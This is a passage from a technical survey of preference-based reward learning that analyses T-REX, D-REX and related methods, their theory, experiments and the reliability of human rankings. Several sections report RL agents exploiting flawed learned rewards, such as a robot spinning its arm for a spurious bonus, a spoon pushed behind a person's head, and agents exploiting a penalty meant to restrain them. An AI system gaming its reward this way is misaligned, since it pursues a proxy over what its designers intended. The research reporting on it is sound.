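$$w^\top(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\epsilon(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\epsilon(s_t)\Big].$$

The first term is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ because the weights are small. Each of the two expectations is at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so together they add at most twice that.

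With $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. A worst-case error of 0.01 per state then requires a shortfall above 2 units of return, and an error of 0.1 requires one above 20, before $\epsilon_\Phi$ is added. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so these thresholds are 2% and 20% of the maximum. At an error of 0.5 the threshold is 100, which no demonstrator's shortfall can exceed. For $\epsilon_\Phi$, suppose one feature equals 1 whenever the walker is upright. An optimal policy that is always upright has a total of 100, and a trained policy that is upright 95% of the time, spread evenly over the episode, has 95, so that gap alone adds 5 to the threshold.

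The condition is stricter than necessary. The term $w^\top(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})$ is how much the optimal policy beats the trained one under the learned reward. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy for that reward, this amount cannot be positive, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ drops out. The error term also makes the condition too strict. A learned reward that is 0.1 too low in every state ranks all policies correctly when episodes never end, but the threshold is still 20.

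Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward, so in practice it is more useful as a guide to what matters. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, which fits T-REX's results on Ant, where it beat the very weak stage 1 demonstrations and lost to the better ones of stage 2. But poor demonstrators also visit fewer of the states that a good policy would reach, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ covers every state, including those missing from the demonstrations. The guarantee also concerns the average demonstration, and beating the best one is harder.

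### How comparisons cut away possible rewards

The reward error is small only if the ranking rules out most wrong rewards. To see how it does so, suppose a walker earns $w_1$ per metre covered and $w_2$ per second upright. Each possible reward is then a point $(w_1, w_2)$ in the plane. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change how trajectories rank, so we can restrict the points to a disc around zero.

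Suppose a judge ranks three attempts:

- A covers 5 metres and stays upright for 3 seconds.
- B covers 2 metres and stays upright for 4 seconds.
- C covers 1 metre and stays upright for 1 second.

Ranking A above B means that $5w_1+3w_2>2w_1+4w_2$, or $3w_1>w_2$. The boundary of this inequality is a straight line through the centre of the disc, and only the points on one side of it satisfy the ranking. With more than two features, the boundary is a flat surface, and the side that satisfies the ranking is called a half-space. Ranking B above C gives a second inequality, $w_1+3w_2>0$. In this example the two boundaries cross at right angles, so a quarter of the disc satisfies both rankings.

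That quarter still contains very different rewards that are all consistent with the judge's rankings. One rewards only distance. Another gives twice as much for each second spent upright as for each metre travelled, so an agent trained on it might do best by standing still. A third rewards distance and slightly penalises being upright.

Brown and colleagues use this picture to compare rankings with ordinary IRL. Proposition 1 shows by example that an expert's behaviour can leave out important parts of the reward. Three actions lead from a start state to three different states, and the expert always chooses the action that leads to the best state. One of the other two states is far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the expert's state and 0 for both alternatives makes the expert optimal, so IRL can learn that reward. If the best state later becomes unreachable, an agent with this reward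 will be indifferent between a mediocre outcome and a disastrous one. Ranking all three trajectories removes the problem because it also orders the two alternatives.

Proposition 2 is more general. An optimal demonstrator gives one half-space of possible rewards for each rival policy, since the optimal policy must do at least as well as every rival. A complete ranking of all policies gives the same half-spaces, plus those from comparing the rivals with each other. The region of rewards that satisfy all the constraints, whose volume Brown and colleagues call the reward ambiguity, therefore cannot be larger with the ranking than with the optimal demonstrator alone.

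The ranking in Proposition 2 covers every policy, including the optimal one, while a T-REX user has perhaps a dozen poor attempts. The proposition therefore does not show that ranking a dozen poor attempts narrows down the possible rewards more than one good demonstration would.

### Testing the 99% figure

Corollary 1 does give a rate. To remove $x\%$ of the ambiguity, it suffices to have

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

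random half-spaces. For $x=99$ this is 6.6, so seven random comparisons would do. The reasoning is that each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that are left, and $1/2^7$ is below 1%.

The halving depends on a simplification in the proof, which treats every wrong reward as equally likely to fail each comparison. In fact a reward close to the true one agrees with nearly all comparisons. In the two-feature example with lines at random angles, a wrong reward at an angle of $\alpha$ degrees from the true one survives a comparison with probability $1-\alpha/180$. Averaging over all angles gives the expected share of the disc that survives $k$ comparisons:

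$$\int_0^1(1-u)^k\,du=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the disc, and 99 leave 1%. With hundreds of features, the corollary is much closer to the truth, at least for the first few comparisons, because most wrong rewards are nearly at right angles to the true one and so have about an even chance of surviving each comparison.

Real comparisons are not random either, and Brown and colleagues call random half-spaces infeasible in practice. If the demonstrations come from one learner at different stages, the better ones tend to be faster, more upright and longer-lasting all at once. The comparisons then define nearly the same half-space, so after the first few, the rest rule out few additional reward functions.

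Many comparisons are also redundant. In the example, ranking A above C gives $4w_1+2w_2>0$, which is the sum of the two earlier conditions and so rules out no further weights. Similarly, the 66 pairwise comparisons among 12 ranked trajectories all follow from the 11 comparisons between neighbours, so T-REX's Atari rankings supplied at most 11 independent half-spaces per game.

The information in a ranking is also limited. Twelve trajectories have $12!=479{,}001{,}600$ possible orders, so learning which is correct provides at most $\log_2(12!)\approx28.8$ bits, or about 29 yes-or-no answers. This is more than 11 because the judge also has to discover which trajectories are neighbours. Training on thousands of short segments instead of whole trajectories adds no information from the judge, only the assumption that the parts of a better attempt are usually better too.

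Each reward network in the robot experiments had three layers of 256 units, and so more than 130,000 weights between those layers alone. The thirty bits in the ranking cannot determine that many weights. The rest depends on the recordings, the shape of the network and the way it trains. There is little theory to predict whether these lead to the right reward, so the result has to be checked empirically.

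### Predicted and true returns in T-REX

In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues tested how well the learned reward extrapolates by plotting predicted return against true return for a wide range of trajectories, many of them much better than any demonstration. If the learned reward extrapolates well, predicted return keeps rising with true return past the best demonstration. It did so on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in all five games. On Pong, Hero and Q\*bert, predicted return followed true return much less closely.

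They also searched for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. On Breakout, the highest-rated screen had many bricks missing and the lowest had none missing. On Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had ever cleared all the aliens. This is probably the clearest sign that the network had learned something about the goal that it could apply beyond the demonstrations. The highest-rated screen on Hero was hard to interpret.

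Q\*bert had one of the three poor plots, but the agent still far outscored the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues watched it play and found that it had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned how the game works, and another agent trained on an equally inaccurate reward might have learned a habit that scored nothing.

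### Why T-REX played long games of Pong

One possible reason the learned reward on Pong favoured long games over winning is that every demonstration was a defeat, the best of them by 6 points. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so among defeats, better play makes the game longer. A 21–0 defeat lasts 21 points, while a 21–15 defeat lasts 36. The pattern reverses for wins, and a 21–0 win is as short as a 21–0 defeat. An agent that had learned to prolong games would therefore play close ones, which is consistent with T-REX's average score of −2.0, equivalent to a 21–19 defeat.

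The sigmoid may have contributed, because it makes every reward positive. The agent then stops collecting reward when the last point ends the game, whether it wins or loses that point. The training data could not correct this, because T-REX compared segments of equal length on Pong, and adding a constant to every reward does not change those comparisons.

But discounting limits the effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so the end of the game should matter to the agent only when it is close. For most of a game, the agent's play would depend on how the predicted reward varies with the ball and the paddles, the parts of the screen that most influenced the prediction. The sigmoid was also used on Breakout and Space Invaders, where surviving longer usually means scoring more, so the same bias would have been harmless or even helpful.

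In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a pure survival bonus of +1 for every step. D-REX, which learns its reward in the same way as T-REX, did better than these agents on every game except Pong. So the learned rewards generally contained more than a survival bonus, but on Pong they were no improvement on one. One could test the sigmoid directly by subtracting a constant from its output and seeing whether the agent starts finishing its games.

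### Accurate predictions and bad policies

The failures on Pong and Hero might be due to having only 12 trajectories. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested reward learning with far more data on three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

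For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. Comparing every pair by true return gave 52,326 labels, nearly 800 times as many as T-REX used for an Atari game. They trained a reward network with the same pairwise loss, then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward.

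| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Predicted return, learned / true reward | True return, learned / true reward | Success rate, learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The networks ordered new pairs of trajectories almost perfectly, but the policies trained on their rewards performed very badly. In all three tasks the bad policy earned a higher predicted return than the good one, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. The networks also did not have to extrapolate to better behaviour than they had seen, because the data included the expert's own trajectories. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has low test error but leads to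 poor behaviour when an agent optimises it.

In nearly all the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between them and the signed difference in their positions rose and fell together. The network relied on the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In Reacher, the recordings contained a slight correlation between joint speed and reward. The agent folded its arm and spun it much faster than in any recording, repeatedly collecting a small bonus.

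In terms of Theorem 1, the typical error on recorded states was small, but the worst-case error was large. Optimisation makes this worse, because an agent that maximises the learned reward in effect searches for states where that reward is too high.

#### Distractor features

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance from the target and the force of the movements. The network also receives joint angles and joint speeds, which are distractors because they don't affect the reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, performance improved drastically, and the more distractors they left in, the worse it got. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Deleting irrelevant inputs is therefore only a partial remedy, and it requires someone to know which inputs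 are irrelevant.

#### Label noise

The researchers also simulated several kinds of imperfect judge. One chose at random with probabilities given by the softmax, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Another gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, a third skipped pairs of two bad attempts, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some reward networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%, so choosing a network by accuracy could easily lead to a worse policy.

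#### Partial observability

A judge may also care about something that is missing from the network's inputs. In a separate comparison on Feeding, a policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward had access to all the relevant features, but only 4.0% of the time when Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A policy with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

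In Itch Scratching, the learned reward did not produce scratching even with distractors removed, perfect labels and all the relevant features visible. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot. Larger networks did not always help either. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the training data, but less closely on the states the trained agent visited.

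Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated robot task of the kind on which T-REX did well. With 780 comparisons the reward was again misidentified, but with 7,140 or more it ranked policies roughly as the true reward did. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX's successes on such tasks are a poor guide to tasks in which several things matter.

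### Attempts to prevent the confusion

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. They first penalized the agent for visiting states unlike the training data, but this made performance worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. They also kept collecting labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new trajectories from the current policy, compared them with the existing data and updated the reward. The policies were still poor, even though test error stayed low. They describe this test as preliminary, and it does not show whether more rounds or better-chosen comparisons would work.

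Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, focused on choosing the comparisons. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents stop when they reach the goal, so still water looks like a sign of success, even though the water settles wherever an agent stops. In another task, the agent has to collect a key, and in training most keys are yellow and most other objects are not.

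IMPEC maintains a single ordered chain of attempts. Its reward network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, so IMPEC can calculate which new attempt would reduce the uncertainty most if its rank were known. The judge compares that attempt with members of the chain until its position is clear, and the program then uses that position to label it against every other attempt in the chain.

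With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks. On a task that required crossing a row of lava, it averaged 17.65 against 8.70. The improvement came mostly from avoiding complete failures. With the standard method, some runs learned the real goal and others learned the false clue, which gave a standard deviation of 12.83 over five runs, against 1.97 for IMPEC. On the key task and one other, the averages were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and they kept the noise in the labels low. A noisier judge could hurt IMPEC more than a method that uses isolated pairs, because one mistake misplaces an attempt in the ranking and can make several derived labels wrong.

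### What suboptimal demonstrators can reveal

All these methods pick one reward out of the many that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the whole set instead and ask how small it can become if every demonstrator is imperfect. They do not use a ranking. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a bound $b_k$ on how far that demonstrator's return is from the best possible one. If $d_k$ is the demonstrator's normalised occupancy measure, the surviving rewards are those for which

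$$\max_d r^\top d-r^\top d_k\le b_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures of all policies. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which its behaviour would be worse than declared. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, and as long as the declared bounds are correct, the true reward stays in it.

A new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink the set if it visits new state-action pairs and is good enough. Theorem 3.5 requires its bound to be smaller than $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is the share of its time spent on pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and $n$ is the number of pairs visited so far. If earlier demonstrators covered 1,000 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, its bound must be below 0.0002. This threshold is small because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. For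 instance, if the reward is spread evenly over the 1,000 visited pairs, the best possible return is only 0.001.

Two further theorems limit the remaining error, measured by how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can look under a surviving reward. Theorem 3.6 shows that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their bounds are tight. Theorem 3.7 is more surprising because it needs no near-optimal demonstrator. It requires only that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared bound rules it out.

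Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing 20 portals, where each demonstrator knows how to use just one. As they increased the number of demonstrators from 1 to 20, the average error of the reward their method selected fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that models demonstrators as noisily rational, the error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A ranking would help little here because the demonstrators are about equally good and differ only in which portal they can use.

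They also prove a negative result about ranking methods. For a T-REX-style estimator, they can construct data sets for which the bound in Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily close to zero while the error of the estimated reward stays above a fixed positive number. The same is true of maximum-entropy IRL. The proof shows that a ranking method can miss information that the demonstrations and their bounds contain, but not how often such data occur.

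In this approach, no demonstrator can rule out a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so counts as perfect by the error measure above. A single strict comparison would rule it out. Kim and colleagues address the problem by choosing, from the rewards that remain, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline, such as a policy that acts at random. They also show how to add known performance gaps between demonstrators as further constraints.

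The bounds are harder to obtain. To set a bound, a person has to know how far a demonstrator is from the best possible return under a reward that nobody has written down. A bound can exclude the true reward if it is too tight, and excludes almost nothing if it is too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

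## Can people rank trajectories reliably?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the ranking came from the task's true return and contained no mistakes. Someone who uses T-REX on a new task has no true return to sort by, so a person has to rank the trajectories.

A person can rank trajectories without being good at the task. Someone who can't steer the two-legged walker can still see that an 8-metre attempt went better than a 2-metre one. But the attempts must differ enough for a viewer to notice, and the recording must show whatever makes one better than another. If several people share the ranking, they must also agree on what "better" means.

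### How many errors T-REX tolerates

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX with artificial ranking errors. They sorted the stage 1 Hopper demonstrations by true return, then swapped randomly chosen adjacent demonstrations. They measured the noise as the share of all pairs in the wrong order, and averaged nine runs at each noise level. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

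Stage 1 has nine demonstrations, which make 36 pairs, so a 15% error rate means only five or six wrong pairs. These errors are also mild, because neighbours in a sorted list tend to have similar returns. A careful judge would probably make mostly this kind of mistake. But a judge who misunderstands the task might rank the worst attempt above the best, and the Hopper test is weak evidence about the effect of errors that large.

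### Crowd workers and Atari videos

To test real people, Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The workers read a short description of a game's goal, watched two of the 12 demonstrations side by side and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, for a total of 396 per game, and the most common label became the training label. The researchers dropped a pair if the vote tied or if "Not Sure" won.

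| Game | Pairs kept (of 66) | Labels correct | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 253.2 | 221.3 | 32 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 | 600 |
| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 655.3 | 747.3 | 600 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −13.0 | −2.0 | −6 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 | 13,235 |
| Q*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,345.8 | 800 |
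| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 | 1,332 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 586.8 | 84 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. With the true ranking, it also did so on Pong and Enduro, for a total of seven.

The paper's main text gives the range of accuracy as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro's 58.6%. The figures also cover only the pairs that were kept after the vote. The 7 to 12 pairs dropped per game were presumably among the hardest, so accuracy on all 66 would probably be lower. However, Brown and colleagues regard the labels as a worst case, because the workers had not produced the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random.

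Accuracy alone does not predict how well the agent will play. On both Beam Rider and Enduro the workers got 34 pairs right, with 20 wrong on Beam Rider and 24 wrong on Enduro. Yet T-REX did as well on Beam Rider as with a perfect ranking, while on Enduro it scored almost nothing. Pong got much worse even though nearly 80% of its labels were correct. (Each score is again the best of three training runs, so Q\*bert's 66,082 is no evidence that mistakes help.)

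The difference may come from T-REX's rule that the segment from the higher-ranked game never starts earlier than the segment it is compared with. Even if the label is wrong, the network learns to prefer later screens, and in Beam Rider an agent that gets further usually scores more. For Enduro the network trained on whole games, so it depended more on the labels. Those labels were barely better than chance. They got 34 of 58 pairs right, and random answers would do at least that well about one time in eight. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

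The vote among six workers should have corrected many individual mistakes. If each worker were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right on about 75% of the pairs that did not tie. The majority did worse than that on Beam Rider and Enduro. Either the workers were close to guessing or several of them made the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

### What a ranking costs

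T-REX used 66 comparisons and DQfD+A used 3,400 labels, but neither number measures human work. A program answered DQfD+A's queries using the true reward. When Brown and colleagues hired people to make T-REX's 66 comparisons, they collected 396 judgments and got fewer than 60 usable labels.

One reliable judge could rank the recordings without comparing every pair. If the judge inserts recordings one at a time into a sorted list, using binary search to find each position, 12 recordings take at most 33 comparisons. For 100 recordings the maximum is 573, while comparing every pair would take 4,950. The method depends on the judge's reliability, because a single wrong answer can put a recording far from its proper place.

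The comparisons also differ in length. T-REX's judge may have to watch two whole games, while methods that collect labels during training usually show short clips. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone on 1.25-second clips. One annotator compared 1,064 pairs, and labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. Annotators who label during training have to stay available throughout, whereas a T-REX judge can finish beforehand but then can't make later corrections.

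### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

T-REX's loss assumes that judges prefer the attempt with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this. They propose that people look at regret, meaning how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

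$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t}r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return an agent can still earn from state $s$.

Suppose the walker can travel at most 15 metres from the start of each of two clips. In the first, it lunges forward 3 metres and ends up toppling over, unable to go any further. In the second, it takes a careful step of 1 metre and ends upright, able to go another 14 metres. The lunge has the higher reward, 3 against 1, but its regret is $15-(3+0)=12$, while the careful step's regret is $15-(1+14)=0$. Most people would probably prefer the careful step.

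Knox and colleagues tested the idea with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught people the value of each object and road surface, then asked them to compare short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward, though both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), compared with 54% for summed reward.

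The regret model also led to better policies when training data were scarce. With plenty of data, rewards learned under either model produced near-optimal driving, but those data included a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, rewards learned under the summed-reward model produced worse driving than choosing actions at random.

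This matters less for T-REX than for methods that show people clips. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models agree when both attempts start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. The value of the final state is then zero and the value of the starting state is the same for both, so only the rewards differ. T-REX's judge ranks whole recordings, which often come close to this case. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a later paper on the same question, notes that many methods train on real human preferences while assuming that those preferences depend on summed reward.

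When chance affects outcomes, ranking trajectories by outcome can also fail to show which decision was better. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe and earn 0, or gamble at even odds between losing 10 and winning $w$. A judge who looks only at outcomes ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss third, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. But the gamble pays off on average only if $w$ is above 10, so the agent cannot learn whether to gamble from even a correct ranking of outcomes. A judge who compared decisions would rank the gamble above the safe choice when $w$ is 11, even after a loss.

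The regret model assumes a more skilled judge, one who can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is less accurate for judges with less expertise, which weakens one of the main attractions of ranking. The regret model also makes learning harder, because the program has to estimate the best possible return under every candidate reward.

#### Changing how people judge

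People can also learn to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran experiments on similar grid tasks, again after teaching participants the true reward. The table shows how often people's choices matched each standard, first in a control group and then in a group the researchers had steered towards that standard.

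| Intervention | Summed reward: control / steered | Regret: control / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number beside each path | 48.6% / 75.3% | 55.9% / 75.8% |
| Training people to use the standard | 53.7% / 75.5% | 68.8% / 75.4% |
| The same training, then judging a new task | 60.0% / 86.3% | 72.9% / 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% / 65.2% | 69.9% / 68.7% |

The control groups' results matter more for T-REX. These people knew exactly what earned points, yet their choices matched the points earned only 49% to 60% of the time and matched regret more often in every experiment. Low agreement with the true return may therefore mean that the judges were applying another standard rather than being careless.

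Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also raised agreement with summed reward by about ten percentage points. Each question group had only nine people and each training group only ten, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Training people to follow the preference rule an algorithm assumes did not always improve what the algorithm learned. In the first training experiment, people learned to choose the path with the higher score so far, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward preferences leave out, such as where zero lies on the reward scale. Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score rule averaged 4.2 and the regret rule 6.3.

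### Recent studies with robots

Real-robot tasks often have no true return against which to check a person's judgments, so researchers measure agreement instead of accuracy. Merk and colleagues compared their annotator's choices with a reward they wrote by hand for a powerloop, a manoeuvre in which a drone flies a vertical circle. The reward favoured fast circular motion and penalised jerky commands and leaving the plane of the circle. Excluding ties, the annotator's choices matched the reward's ranking on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

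The annotator had designed that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward, because smoothness, timing and overall impression are hard to express in such a formula. That is plausible, since the policy trained on the annotator's choices flew the powerloop on a real 220-gram drone. But some of the disagreement could be error in judging clips that last just over a second. The researchers leave comparisons between independent annotators to future work, and without repeated judgments of the same pairs, it is hard to tell whether the annotator applied a different standard from the reward's or made mistakes.

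They also note that people can see the shape of a drone's flight path, but not how much energy it used or exactly how fast it rotated, and that viewers' judgments depend on the camera angle.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers saw each segment's true return above the animation, to help them choose when a pair was ambiguous. Most of them still chose the segment with the lower return in ambiguous pairs, because behaviour with a high return can look clumsy or indirect.

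The interface used to display trajectories can change which one a person chooses. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each participant judged the same 25 pairs of robot trajectories in three different interfaces. Some participants were considerably more consistent than others in choosing the same trajectory across interfaces, and the researchers recommend using one interface throughout.

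Despite these problems, researchers still use human comparisons to evaluate robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes RoboArena, which ranks finished policies by having people compare them without knowing which is which. The survey also describes B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with simulated judges that make controlled kinds of mistakes. These judges are useful for comparing algorithms, but they make only the mistakes their designers thought of.

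### When a ranking is too much to ask

Similar demonstrations are hard to rank reliably. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the better of two attempts 88% of the time when their returns differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by taking demonstrations from different stages of an agent's training, which gave them a wide range of quality. Twelve recordings of the same competent operator might all be similar in quality. Confusing two similar demonstrations does little harm in a varied list, but in this set almost every pair would be easy to confuse.

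Long recordings are also hard to rank because the judge has to reduce each one to a single verdict. One household robot might load a dishwasher perfectly and then drop a plate, while another loads it badly and drops nothing. T-REX would apply the judge's verdict to every segment, including the perfect loading. Asking people to rank short clips would avoid this, but it would take many more comparisons, and people seem most likely to judge by regret instead of reward when they compare clips.

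When a task has several objectives, even careful judges can produce labels that no reward function fits. Suppose three judges rank attempts A, B and C. The first cares most about speed and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about smoothness and ranks them B, C, A, and the third cares most about safety and ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of returns fits all three results, and T-REX's loss is lowest when the three attempts have equal predicted returns. The judges could agree on priorities beforehand, but they would then have to decide how to trade speed against safety, which is part of the reward design that ranking was supposed to avoid.

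Sometimes nobody is left who can judge a data set. Most people can make little sense of a log of joint angles and torques without video, and the people who knew what an old recording was for may no longer be available. In *Good Better Best*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) object to human annotations because they may be missing and because labels that seem right to people may not reflect the demonstrator's real skill. Tien and colleagues found that even an accurate ranking can teach the wrong reward, so a user who obtains one still has to test the resulting policy.

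## Rankings produced without a human judge

Sometimes the way trajectories were produced suggests how to rank them. A learner's later attempts are usually better than its first ones. A program can also generate attempts and degrade some more than others, then rank them by how much it degraded them. Nobody has to watch the recordings, but the ranking is accurate only if the later or less degraded attempts are in fact better.

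### Time order

In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues repeated their robot experiments with the same demonstrations, ranked by when they were produced instead of by true return. The demonstrations came from a PPO agent in training, so the earliest ranked worst and the latest ranked best. The table shows the distances travelled.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
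|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

T-REX did better with time order than with the true ranking in four cases and worse in four. Its lead on HalfCheetah stage 3 is weak evidence, because the standard deviation over 25 trials was 57.43 with time order, compared with 3.84 with the true ranking. On Ant stage 2 the agent barely moved, but T-REX also did badly there with the true ranking, so errors in the order cannot be the main cause. Brown and colleagues name Ant stage 2 as the only case where GAIL or BCO beat time-ordered T-REX, but their results include another,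 Hopper stage 3, where GAIL reached 12.63.

The method assumes that later demonstrations are better. That assumption suited these tests well because the learner was an algorithm improving on the task's true reward. A person who practises may tire, or may switch to a better technique that makes their performance worse at first. Dates also don't help to rank demonstrations from someone who has stopped improving, or when there is only one demonstration.

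### How D-REX makes its own ranking

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs neither dates nor a range of quality in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning. They used one 1,000-step demonstration for each robot task and ten games for each Atari title.
2. Run the clone with added noise. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the clone's action otherwise. The robots had 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each. The Atari games had five levels from 0.02 to 1, with 20 runs at each.
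3. Rank the runs by noise level, the least noisy first. Runs at the same level tie.
4. Train a reward network on segments of these runs with T-REX's pairwise loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward with PPO.

As the noise increases, the two-legged walker spends less time upright, so the network learns to give upright states a higher reward. Features that are equally common at every noise level should have little effect on the learned reward.

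The procedure also produces far more comparisons than a human judge could. Five noise levels make ten pairs, and each pair gives $20\times20=400$ pairs of runs, or 4,000 per Atari game. But unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions for the cloning step. It also has to run the noisy clone before it can learn a reward, which is harmless in a simulator but would mean letting a real robot act at random.

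### What the noise has to do

D-REX rests on two assumptions: the demonstrator does better than random behaviour, and more noise makes the clone worse. A short calculation from the D-REX paper shows how they are connected. Suppose there are $|A|$ possible actions, exactly one of them is right in each state, and the clone picks it with probability $\beta$. With noise $\epsilon$, the probability of a mistake is

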